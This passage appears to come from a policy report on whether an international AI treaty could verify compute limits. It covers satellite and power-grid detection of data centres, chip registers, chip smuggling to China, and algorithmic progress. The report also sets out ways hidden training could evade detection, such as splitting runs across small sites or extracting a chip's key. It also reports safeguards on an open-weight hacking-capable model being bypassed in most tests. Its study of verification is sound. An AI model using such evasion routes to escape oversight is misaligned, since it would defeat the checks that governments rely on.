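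No other country is known to have followed the United States in accepting applications to mine in international waters on its own authority, and nobody has yet mined the seabed on a commercial scale anywhere. More than 40 governments want mining to wait until scientists know more about its environmental risks, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). The Convention forbids members to recognise mineral rights acquired outside its rules. Members could therefore come under pressure not to process or buy the nodules, which would give the Authority's supporters some influence over a company they cannot license.

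The United States is not a party to the Convention, so the strongest argument that it is breaking international law is that the common heritage principle has become customary law, which binds even states that never signed. Berman, Owley and Broad describe that status as disputed in *Using International Law to Protect Marine Biodiversity from Deep-Sea Mining*. They argue that international law requires a moratorium either way, until science shows that marine life can be adequately protected from mining. If they are right, the Authority could not lawfully approve the mining that some of its contractors want.

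The companies announced their applications, the American government published them, and journalists mapped the claims. The other members could see what was happening, but that gave them no means of stopping it. The Authority's difficulty has more to do with the absence of a powerful state and the commercial value of the minerals. Its slowness in finishing the mining rules also contributed.

### Which causes can be told apart

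A treaty did not need a geographic boundary to work, and having one was not enough. States agreed to limit warships and missiles without one. Orbit has never had an agreed lower edge, and states concluded a treaty covering it in 1967 but none on anti-satellite weapons a decade later. The deep seabed has a legal boundary, but a company is preparing to cross it with American permission. Boundaries did help in a smaller way where they coincided with isolation, as in Antarctica, by making inspection easier.

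Visibility mattered more, provided that outsiders could tell from what they saw whether a state was complying. Observers could track satellites throughout the Cold War, but they lost the ability to infer a satellite's purpose from its orbit and equipment. Distinguishability, or how easily outsiders can tell what a technology is for, is therefore the strongest candidate for the cause. It fell over time for satellites and rose for rockets, and the prospects for agreement changed with it each time. The missile treaties of 1979 and 1987 strengthen the case, because the same governments reached them while their talks about satellites were failing.

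The effect of low stakes is harder to separate from the effects of the other conditions in the three commons. When governments agreed on Antarctica and the Moon, few actors could get there, their activities were easy to recognise, and nobody was giving up anything they urgently wanted. All these conditions favoured the treaties. The seabed looked similar in 1982, when commercial mining was a distant prospect, but the rules came under pressure once companies thought they could make money there.

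Agreements outside the commons help to separate the effect of low stakes from that of detectable violations. Long-range missiles were among the most important weapons either superpower had, yet the two agreed to limit them once each could count the other's. For biological weapons, the conditions were reversed. The United States had renounced its own in 1969, so it gave up little by joining the 1972 convention, but outsiders could not tell a weapons laboratory from a vaccine laboratory. The Soviet Union also signed, then secretly expanded its programme. Low stakes for one side were enough to get a ban signed, but not to make the other side comply.

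The number of actors is the least certain factor. The Soviet Union and the United States dominated space in 1967, and more than 70 countries now have satellites or other assets there. But the anti-satellite talks failed when only two governments had to agree, so growth in the number of actors cannot have caused that failure. On the seabed, one powerful state outside the Authority has been enough to give companies another route to a license. For rules that companies must follow, the seabed case suggests that getting every state able to license them to join matters more than the total number of members.

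## Can AI hardware be found and counted?

The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit relied on tracking systems that could detect a serious breach. An AI treaty that relied on chips would similarly need a way to find hardware that a party had not declared. The difficulty depends mostly on how much hardware is in one place. A site with 100,000 chips uses as much electricity as a city, while 16 chips use about as much as 20 homes.

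### Large data centres

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, publishes a database of large AI data centres. Its staff start from company announcements, news reports and social media posts, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. These sources often give only a town or a county, so the staff search satellite images of the area for the building. From above, a data centre can resemble a warehouse or a factory, but the staff can recognise it by the combination of cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, the staff found likely buildings there and confirmed them by comparing them with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

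Local permits fill some of the gaps. An American data centre normally needs an air-quality permit because its diesel generators pollute, and the permit documents list the number of generators and the power of each. Operators often install enough backup power to run the whole site, so the generators' combined capacity roughly indicates the site's maximum demand. This estimate is less reliable for the largest sites, where backup capacity is sometimes much smaller than demand.

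Cooling equipment gives a separate estimate of a site's power, since almost all the electricity that computers use turns into heat. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to model how much heat a unit can remove, given its type and the number and width of its fans. The staff count the units in a satellite image, add up their capacity and subtract a share for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide. Their model gave a capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure in a permit document. They then estimate the number of chips by dividing the site's power by the power that each chip and its share of the server needs. If they don't know which chips are inside, they assume the types that the owner was buying at the time.

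Epoch AI's power estimates can be far off when its staff misidentify equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1,500 MW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The errors are usually smaller, and Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That is accurate enough to identify a major AI data centre but not to detect the removal of a few thousand chips, because at a site with 100,000 chips, an error of that size is equivalent to tens of thousands of chips.

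*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a report from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), compared satellite images with company announcements at two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, Tennessee. The announcements did not always match the activity on the ground. The report was partly a reply to Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who had argued in 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they use. FAS concedes that satellites cannot photograph chips indoors, but argues that their images can be used to check construction and make broad estimates of capacity.

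Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports that the database covered 13 American sites, with about 15% of the world's AI compute, when it launched in November 2025. A year later it covered 99 sites, still mostly in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that these sites had 46% of the AI compute in operation on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. A large part of the world's AI compute, and perhaps most of it, is therefore at 99 sites, fewer than the 115 facilities that national programmes listed in Antarctica.

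The same techniques work in a rival's territory without its permission. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of computing equipment, with the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s. In a satellite image from August, streaks of colour on some of the cooling fans showed that they were turning, so Epoch AI concluded that the building was in use. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1,246 MW and the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. Huawei's site uses about two and a half times as much electricity per unit of computing power, so a data centre full of Chinese chips should be easier to see than an equally capable one full of Nvidia's.

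### From a training run to megawatts

Whether observers could notice a forbidden training run depends on how much electricity it needs. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, works this out for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about 28 times as large as the earlier example with 400 billion parameters. The run lasts 740 days and uses H100s, each of which can perform at most 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. Parshall assumes a utilisation of 40%, meaning that each chip achieves 40% of its maximum, since chips spend some of their time waiting for data. Over the whole run, one chip then performs

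0.4 × (1.979 × 10¹⁵) × (740 × 86,400) ≈ 5.06 × 10²² FLOP,

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. The number of chips needed is

10²⁷ ÷ (5.06 × 10²²) ≈ 19,800.

With its share of the server, each H100 uses about 1 kilowatt, and cooling adds roughly 60%. The site therefore needs

19,800 × 1.6 kilowatts ≈ 32 MW,

as much as about 26,000 American homes.

Most developers would not want to wait two years, and finishing the same run in 100 days would take about 146,000 chips and 234 MW. But the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of the compute in that run. Training at that limit would need only about 146 chips and a quarter of a megawatt for 100 days. Whether satellites could detect a breach therefore depends largely on where negotiators set the limit.

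### Below 10 megawatts

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI through hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten work for the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on catastrophic risks. Four of the proposals cap the size of training runs, at limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The paper divides enforcement into three sub-problems: preventing monitored sites from breaking the rules, making sure that every new chip goes to a monitored site, and finding undeclared existing chips. For each, it looks for an "enforcement breaking point", the threshold below which the available measures stop working.

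Koopmanschap and Barten think AI hardware at monitored sites can, in principle, always be controlled. If inspectors can't establish what the chips are doing, officials can cut the power to the building, however few chips it contains. New chips also remain controllable for now, because they come from a handful of factories that governments could monitor or, in the worst case, close. That would change if somebody could make AI chips in a small secret factory, which Koopmanschap and Barten don't expect in the next few years.

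Undeclared chips are harder, because officials cannot switch off a site they have not found. As the size threshold falls, each site becomes harder to spot and more buildings could contain one. A site with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 10 MW, has unusually large cooling equipment for the size of the building. At a tenth of that capacity, the cooling looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and at a hundredth, nothing distinctive is visible from outside. A 2023 estimate put the worldwide number of data centres at 335 to 1,325 above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

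The 10 MW limit for satellite detection is based on one small test. Joshua Clymer wrote a program that classifies satellite images of buildings, and it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample. It missed all the smaller ones, but the sample included only four. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the test does not establish how small a site an intelligence agency could detect. It may also understate the difficulty, since classifying a prepared set of images is easier than searching a country. FAS concentrated on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, and Epoch AI warns that there are many data centres below 100 MW, which could add up to a significant amount of compute. A 20 MW data centre is probably recognisable in a satellite image, but it could still be missing from the public databases because nobody has looked at the right image.

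All these figures assume that the operator is not trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a government were hiding sites, nobody could rule out undeclared ones of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a site of the larger size would be hard to keep secret. Their analysis does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

### The electricity grid

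Parshall's study starts from the smallest cluster that matters under the Scher draft, 16 H100s, which no satellite could pick out. With cooling, such a cluster uses about 26 kilowatts. It runs day and night, whereas most businesses use much less power when they are closed. Engineers measure this with the load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand. It is about 0.5 for a typical business and close to 1 for a training cluster.

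Parshall used American data to estimate how much a cluster would stand out. A government survey suggests that about 943,000 of the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings use more than 25 kilowatts on average. In a sample of 796 metered buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had a typical load factor above 0.9. A cluster with its own electricity meter would therefore belong to a very small group of customers, and inspectors could visit them all. Homes are even less likely locations, since the average American household uses only 1.2 kilowatts.

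Utilities can also look for unexplained demand further up the grid by comparing the power measured on lines leaving their substations with the total recorded by customers' meters. The two amounts should match, apart from small losses. In measurements from the California Institute of Technology campus, a 26-kilowatt jump was five to seven times as large as the normal background variation. The Canadian utility BC Hydro used a similar comparison in the 2010s to look for cannabis growers stealing electricity. Parshall estimates that each of their sites used 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as a 16-chip cluster. BC Hydro eventually reduced the theft by more than 80%.

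The method is weaker when a cluster shares a meter with a larger business. Grid data then only narrow down the places to inspect, and Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites would remain. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 131 clusters of 16 chips working together for two years. Inspectors would not have to find them all, because one would expose the run. If they choose sites at random and always recognise a cluster when they visit one, the number of visits *n* that gives them a 95% chance of success follows from

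(1 − 131/235,000)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 5,400.

Spread over two years, that is about 2,700 visits a year. The American workplace safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

| Size of the run | Clusters of 16 chips | Inspections a year | Inspections a year, worst case for inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | about 24,000 | about 40,000 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 | about 2,600 | about 6,700 |
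| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 | about 270 | about 800 |

Larger runs take fewer inspections to detect because they use more sites, and finding any one of them could expose the run. By the same arithmetic, a run at the Scher draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would need only one or two clusters over two years, and inspectors would have to make around 100,000 visits a year to have a 95% chance of finding one. Random inspections could plausibly enforce a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP in the United States, but not the lower limit in the Scher draft, the treaty from which Parshall took the size of the clusters.

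Parshall leaves out electricity that never passes through the public grid. Parshall also assumes that the meters can be trusted, which is a bigger problem for a treaty between rivals. The American government could use the method to look for companies' undeclared clusters on its own soil, but China would have to rely on American readings or install its own equipment in American substations. Detailed records of electricity use also reveal a lot about ordinary customers. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of households and businesses that used a lot of electricity, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, went to court over the practice.

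### Counting chips instead of buildings

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that verification should track chips rather than depend on finding secret data centres, mainly because developers may learn to spread a training run over many smaller sites. They calculate that a site with 5,000 H100s would use about 6 MW, which they consider too little for power use to reliably reveal the site. Aaron Scher later led the work on the draft treaty.

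A rule about data centres would also cover too much. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, AI used less than a fifth of data centres' electricity, although its share has probably grown since. Inspectors would have spent most of their time at sites with no AI chips, including some that run governments' classified networks. But fewer than 20 factories make the chips that a treaty would cover, which is few enough for a chip register like the one Sastry and colleagues describe. Scher and Thiergart would still monitor data centre construction as a check on the register.

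They describe two ways to check that a registered chip stays where its owner says it is. Inspectors could count the chips at each site and leave cameras behind, which existing technology allows but which requires access to the building. Or the chip could answer signals from servers in known places. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server, and using several servers can narrow down the area. The chip would sign its replies with a secret digital key. If somebody extracted the key, another device could answer in the chip's place, so the method depends on hardware that resists tampering.

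No such register exists, but public estimates give a rough idea of how many chips outsiders can trace without one. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which 15.7 million, or 78%, could be traced to the company that owned them. Data centres that Epoch AI had identified held about 15%. Of the 4.5 million chips not traced to a company, 1.12 million belonged to Chinese owners and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of this remainder is also traceable, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

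Outsiders still know much more about who bought the world's AI chips than about where they are. But the gap between 78% and 15% is out of date, because the 15% dates from the launch of Epoch AI's database and the share is now 46%. The "chips" also seem to be H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) describes 1 million H100-equivalents as about 5% of the world total.

Even that knowledge is indirect. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* bases its estimates on chipmakers' revenue, companies' statements and outside analysts' research, and nobody checks serial numbers. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had not subtracted some of Oracle's chips from the group of other owners. This overstated the group by about 1 million H100-equivalents, as many as Koopmanschap and Barten consider unaccounted for in total.

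Governments with access to factory and sales records could do much better. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute, so a few declarations would cover most of it. The rapid growth of chip production would also help once a register existed. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, chips sold in the past year account for about 60% of all the AI compute ever sold. If every new chip were registered, the undeclared older ones would soon be a small share of the total, and they would gradually wear out. Koopmanschap and Barten write that if no new chips can escape registration, the search for hidden ones is necessary only when the treaty begins. Delay would make that search larger, because each year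 without a register adds more unregistered compute than all the previous years together.

### Export controls as a field test

The United States has tried to keep advanced AI chips out of China since October 2022, and has tightened its rules several times. These controls are the closest thing to a large-scale test of chip tracking. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents of compute into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI compute at the time, but roughly a third of China's.

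Epoch AI estimated the number of AI chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first estimate started from court documents and press investigations, which described the diversion of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, though most of these allegations remained unproven. Epoch AI then allowed for undiscovered cases, assuming that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, and arrived at roughly 530,000. The second estimate multiplied the number of dealers in China by the volume each one probably handled, which gave about 700,000. The first estimate depends heavily on the assumed detection rate, which Epoch AI based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud because no one has measured it for chips.

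Other estimates are similar but not independent. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, built on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) to estimate 452,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's calculation for dealers drew on the same work. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers' claims about their stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

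Customs statistics provide a separate check. China recorded 3.8 billion dollars of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only 0.6 billion dollars of such exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than 3 billion dollars' worth of smuggled chips, but trade figures can also differ for innocent reasons. Searches of individual records have found far less. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation in Washington, searched Chinese government procurement records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months. It also identified 50 suspicious shipments, worth about 13.4 million dollars, in trade data from Southeast Asia and India. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem, and the difference between 56 chips and hundreds of thousands suggests that little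 of the trade leaves an explicit public record.

The largest official case concerns servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro. Prosecutors allege that several of its employees diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that was sending them on to China. On 8 December 2026, the Justice Department unsealed a new indictment that adds a Chinese executive and accuses him of working on behalf of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). Some of the customers allegedly had ties to the Chinese military, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), an AFP report.

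Megaspeed had already attracted suspicion because more than a third of its chips were missing. Epoch AI cites press reports that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's own survey of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. In its April report, Epoch AI treated Megaspeed and Supermicro as separate cases, which together made up about 90% of the diversion it had documented. The December indictment links them, so some chips may have been counted twice. If so, the documented total is below 300,000, and the estimate based on it should probably be lower too.

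A smaller case has already led to a plea deal, according to which 1,776 H100s linked to a company called Hao Global probably reached China. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counted five federal prosecutions by the start of December and reported that the Commerce Department would require licences for shipments of advanced chips to five countries, with an exception for American companies.

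Prosecutors also allege in the indictment that the defendants deceived American officials who came to check on servers that had already left for China. Inspectors under a chip treaty could be deceived in the same way if they only counted machines, so they would need to confirm the identity of individual chips.

A 3% loss might be acceptable for many goods that customs officers control, but even a small share of AI chips provides a lot of compute. The 660,000 H100-equivalents are about 33 times what Parshall's two-year run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need. The known smugglers mostly sold to many buyers, so this compute is probably not in one place. Even so, if the same share of chips went undeclared under a treaty, it could be enough for several very large training runs.

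If China joined a treaty, officials would have advantages they lack now. Selling restricted chips is legal in China, so dealers there can advertise them openly and the authorities have no duty to stop them. Under a treaty, the Chinese government would have to declare the country's chips and act against dealers who hid them. But if the government decided to cheat, it would have more power to obstruct inspectors than the private businesspeople charged in the American cases. A register can also show that chips are missing without showing where they went, as the count at Megaspeed did months before prosecutors described the company's alleged part in the trade.

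## Does controlling hardware control what AI can do?

Governments care about what AI models can do, but they would limit compute because capability is much harder to measure. Even if inspectors could account for every AI chip in the world, their count would be useful only while a given amount of compute yielded roughly the same capability. Better algorithms weaken that connection, as do using more computation when a model runs, copying finished models, and training weaker models on stronger models' answers.

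### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same result with less training compute. For example, they change the design of the network or divide their compute differently between parameters and tokens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that put the improvement at two- to sixfold a year. At sixfold a year, the 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the earlier example would fall in two years to 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

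Other estimates are much higher. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and colleagues wrote their draft, and his paper lists ways a treaty like theirs could fail. The 60-fold figure also appears in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong. That figure measures how much less compute later developers need each year to match what somebody has already achieved. Followers may well improve faster than leaders, because they can borrow published methods and already know the goal is attainable.

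The estimates disagree partly because there is little data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models that reached the same estimated capability with different amounts of compute, and fits a trend line wherever at least three models qualify. The paper also calculates how much capability rises each year at a fixed compute budget. The results range from 0.1 to 1.6 units on its scale, with a median of about 0.4. Outsiders also lack good compute figures for many proprietary models. In the LessWrong discussion, a defender of the high estimate agreed that this was a weakness but expected it to make the estimate too low.

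Many algorithmic improvements also help large training runs more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each token, might make a run of 10²⁰ FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes of this kind: the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a new balance between model size and training data.

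Some of the apparent improvement in algorithms may therefore come from larger training runs. That would help a treaty that limits training compute, because anyone training below the limit would gain less from new methods than published rates of algorithmic progress suggest. But a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would have been large a few years ago, so much of the gain might remain under a limit set at that level.

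### How long a threshold lasts

Suppose that a capability needs *C* FLOP of training today, that a treaty bans runs above *T* FLOP, and that better algorithms divide the necessary compute by *f* every year. After *t* years the capability needs *C* ÷ *f*ᵗ, which equals the threshold when

*t* = log(*C* ÷ *T*) ÷ log *f*.

The largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. With that starting point, the Scher draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and a threefold improvement each year,

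*t* = log 100 ÷ log 3 ≈ 4.2 years.

The table also covers the draft's lower threshold of 10²² FLOP.

| Yearly fall in training compute | Years until the run is legal with approval (10²⁴ FLOP) | Years until it needs no notice (10²² FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 2.2 |

Starting from a larger run adds surprisingly little time. At the threefold rate, a run five times as large would stay above each threshold for about a year and a half longer. The 60-fold row best suits capabilities that already exist when the treaty begins, because it measures the rate of catching up. For capabilities nobody has reached, the slower rates are probably a better guide.

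A treaty that governs a fixed place still applies there when the place becomes cheaper to reach. Rockets have become much cheaper since 1967, and many more states and companies use them, so governments have more launches to watch. But putting a nuclear weapon in orbit is still illegal. If the voyage to Antarctica cost a tenth as much, inspectors might have more stations to visit, but the treaty would still cover all of them because it applies everywhere south of 60° South. A compute threshold covers less as training becomes more efficient. A model that is illegal to train one year becomes legal to train a few years later, once it needs less compute, although nobody has amended the treaty or broken it.

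The table assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate under the treaty. They might improve more slowly, because researchers need large experiments to test methods that work best at large scale. The Scher draft would deliberately slow progress by restricting research, and Barnett thinks some restrictions would be necessary if governments wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months. Officials could track the leading researchers and interview them regularly. Barnett thinks so few people can advance the frontier that a government would struggle to recruit many of them in secret. That advantage disappears if AI systems can do the research themselves.

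### The price of running a model

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published by Epoch AI in September, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess fell about 13-fold a year. This is a different measure from the figures for training. In January 2025, OpenAI's model o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

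How fast the cost of reaching a given score falls depends on the test and on how long ago a model first reached that score. Roodman and Bye found that the cost falls at a rate of about 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competitors arrive. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold a year on another.

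All these figures measure the cost of an answer, so they cannot replace *f* in the formula for training. Prices can fall because chips get cheaper or sellers cut their margins, even if training methods stay the same. Training compute can even rise while running costs fall. For example, a developer could halve the example model to 200 billion parameters and train it on 45 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training would take 1.5 times as much compute, while each answer would take half as much. If the smaller model performed equally well, users would get the same quality at a lower running cost, even though a treaty's inspectors would see a larger training run.

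A drop in the price of a model's answers is still relevant to a treaty. It lets people who could never have trained the model afford its existing capabilities, and lets current users use more computation on each problem.

### Extra computation at run time

A model can often do better on a hard problem if it generates lengthy working before its final answer. The user can also run it many times and keep the best attempt, which works especially well if a computer can check the results. Both methods add capability after training without changing the model file.

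These amounts are tiny compared with training. If the 400-billion-parameter model generates 100,000 tokens while working on a problem and the user asks for 100 attempts, it uses 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in total, 10,000 times as much as for a thousand-token answer. One H100 could do that arithmetic in about five and a half hours. The training run used as much compute as 4.5 million such problems, so a threshold on training compute would not capture the difference.

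Barnett argues that because of this, governments might eventually have to monitor how people run models as well as how they train them. He adds that the problem may be manageable if only large clusters can supply the computation needed for dangerous results, because inspectors would already be watching those clusters. He worries more about models that can automate AI research, since running them could produce better algorithms without any large training run.

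A chip count becomes ambiguous when running AI models matters as much as training them. Chips are normally counted in H100-equivalents, which measure arithmetic capacity, but how fast a chip can run a model also depends on its memory and its connections to other chips. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in one year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. A register that recorded only arithmetic capacity would have understated this growth by a factor of about 1.8.

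### Copies

The best open-weight models are now months behind the best proprietary ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap by finding the day when a publicly available proprietary model first reached an open-weight model's score on an index of many tests. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score a proprietary model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap shows no clear trend, since Llama 3.1, from the American company Meta, was 71 days behind when it was released in 2024.

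Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months on tests of hacking ability. Raschka notes that companies may have had private models with the same scores before they released anything, so the true lag behind the laboratories could be longer.

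Hacking also shows what the lag means in practice. This spring, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders of computer systems, because the model could build sophisticated attacks on its own. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, reported that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai had similarly strong abilities. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but a US government assessment ranked GLM-5.3 as the open-weight model with the strongest hacking abilities. The restricted release gave defenders time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, so a delay of a few months had some value.

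Once a developer has published a model, people need very little hardware to run it. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte. Thirteen H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, can hold that much, and under the Scher draft, people may keep clusters of up to 16 without declaring them. A user who stores the parameters at lower precision needs fewer chips. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that fit on a single consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier (*top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*).

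Governments could forbid developers to publish a dangerous model, but they could not easily confirm that every copy had been deleted. Ordinary training leaves many copies, because the developer spreads the model over many chips and saves it at intervals. A company could also secretly extract a copy from its own secure hardware. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

### Training on a stronger model's answers

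A developer that cannot copy a stronger proprietary model can still learn from it through distillation. The developer sends that model many questions, stores the answers, and trains its own model to reproduce them. It also collects the stronger model's step-by-step working where it can. The weaker model then learns from good solutions it would otherwise have had to find by trial and error.

The training itself is cheap. If a developer collected ten billion tokens of answers and used them once to train a 400-billion-parameter model, it would need

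6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10¹⁰ = 2.4 × 10²² FLOP,

less than a thousandth of what the original training took. The Scher draft allows up to 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model, so this would be within its limit, though developers would need approval for it.

In September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). They allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai extracted billions of tokens from the models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and used resellers and shared subscriptions to get around geographic restrictions. The agencies say this saved the companies time and money in training frontier models. They accept that distillation is a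 legitimate research technique, but object to its use against American companies' terms.

The NSA, CISA and FBI describe these campaigns as the core of the companies' development strategy. If that is right, hardware limits on China would restrain those companies less than they seem to, as long as the companies could still access American models.

Even if the agencies exaggerate, chip counts are a poor guide to how far behind China is. The estimates of chip smuggling imply that China had only about a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A year later, Moonshot AI's Kimi was three months behind the best proprietary model on Raschka's measure. Finke uses an estimate of about seven months for China's lag behind the United States, but even that is much shorter than a tenfold difference in hardware might suggest.

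### What a limit on compute could still do

Copying and distillation spread existing capabilities, but the leading developers still rely on enormous amounts of hardware to create new ones. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and that Anthropic's spending on computing power and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to almost $10 billion in just the third quarter of 2026. If a treaty stopped everyone from training more capable models in large clusters, followers would soon run out of better models to copy.

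This defence depends on the leaders accepting the limit too. American export controls do not meet that condition, because they leave American companies free to build better models, which others then imitate. The defence also requires governments to act before anyone builds a model that is too dangerous, since they could not be sure of deleting it afterwards. And it assumes that the danger comes from the most capable general models, but Sastry and colleagues warn that specialised models, including military ones, may need far less compute and call for other kinds of control.

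The number of chips also limits how many copies of a model can run at once. A cluster of 16 H100s running the example model could generate at most about 8,000 tokens a second. To run a million agents at 50 tokens a second each, a government would need at least 100,000 H100s, and a site of that size is hard to hide. A limit on hardware could therefore restrain a state that hoped to automate much of its weapons research or its economy. It would do little to prevent harms that need only a few copies, such as designing a pathogen or attacking a hospital's computers.

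Governments could also lower the threshold as algorithms improve, for example at the yearly reviews that Sastry and colleagues recommend. But they would also have to lower the size limit on undeclared clusters. Sixteen H100s need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. If the compute needed for the same capability fell threefold a year, the equivalent threshold after three years would be 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, which a single H100 could reach in 14 months. Barnett expects control through compute to become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip is ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

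Well before that point, officials would be searching for sites too small to recognise from outside. They would also have to agree on how fast to lower the limit, even though estimates of algorithmic progress differ by a factor of 20 or more. Each reduction would bring more universities and ordinary businesses under the treaty. Developers could also split a run between many small sites. Barnett suggests that governments could respond by limiting the memory of undeclared clusters, which would also make large downloaded models harder to run.

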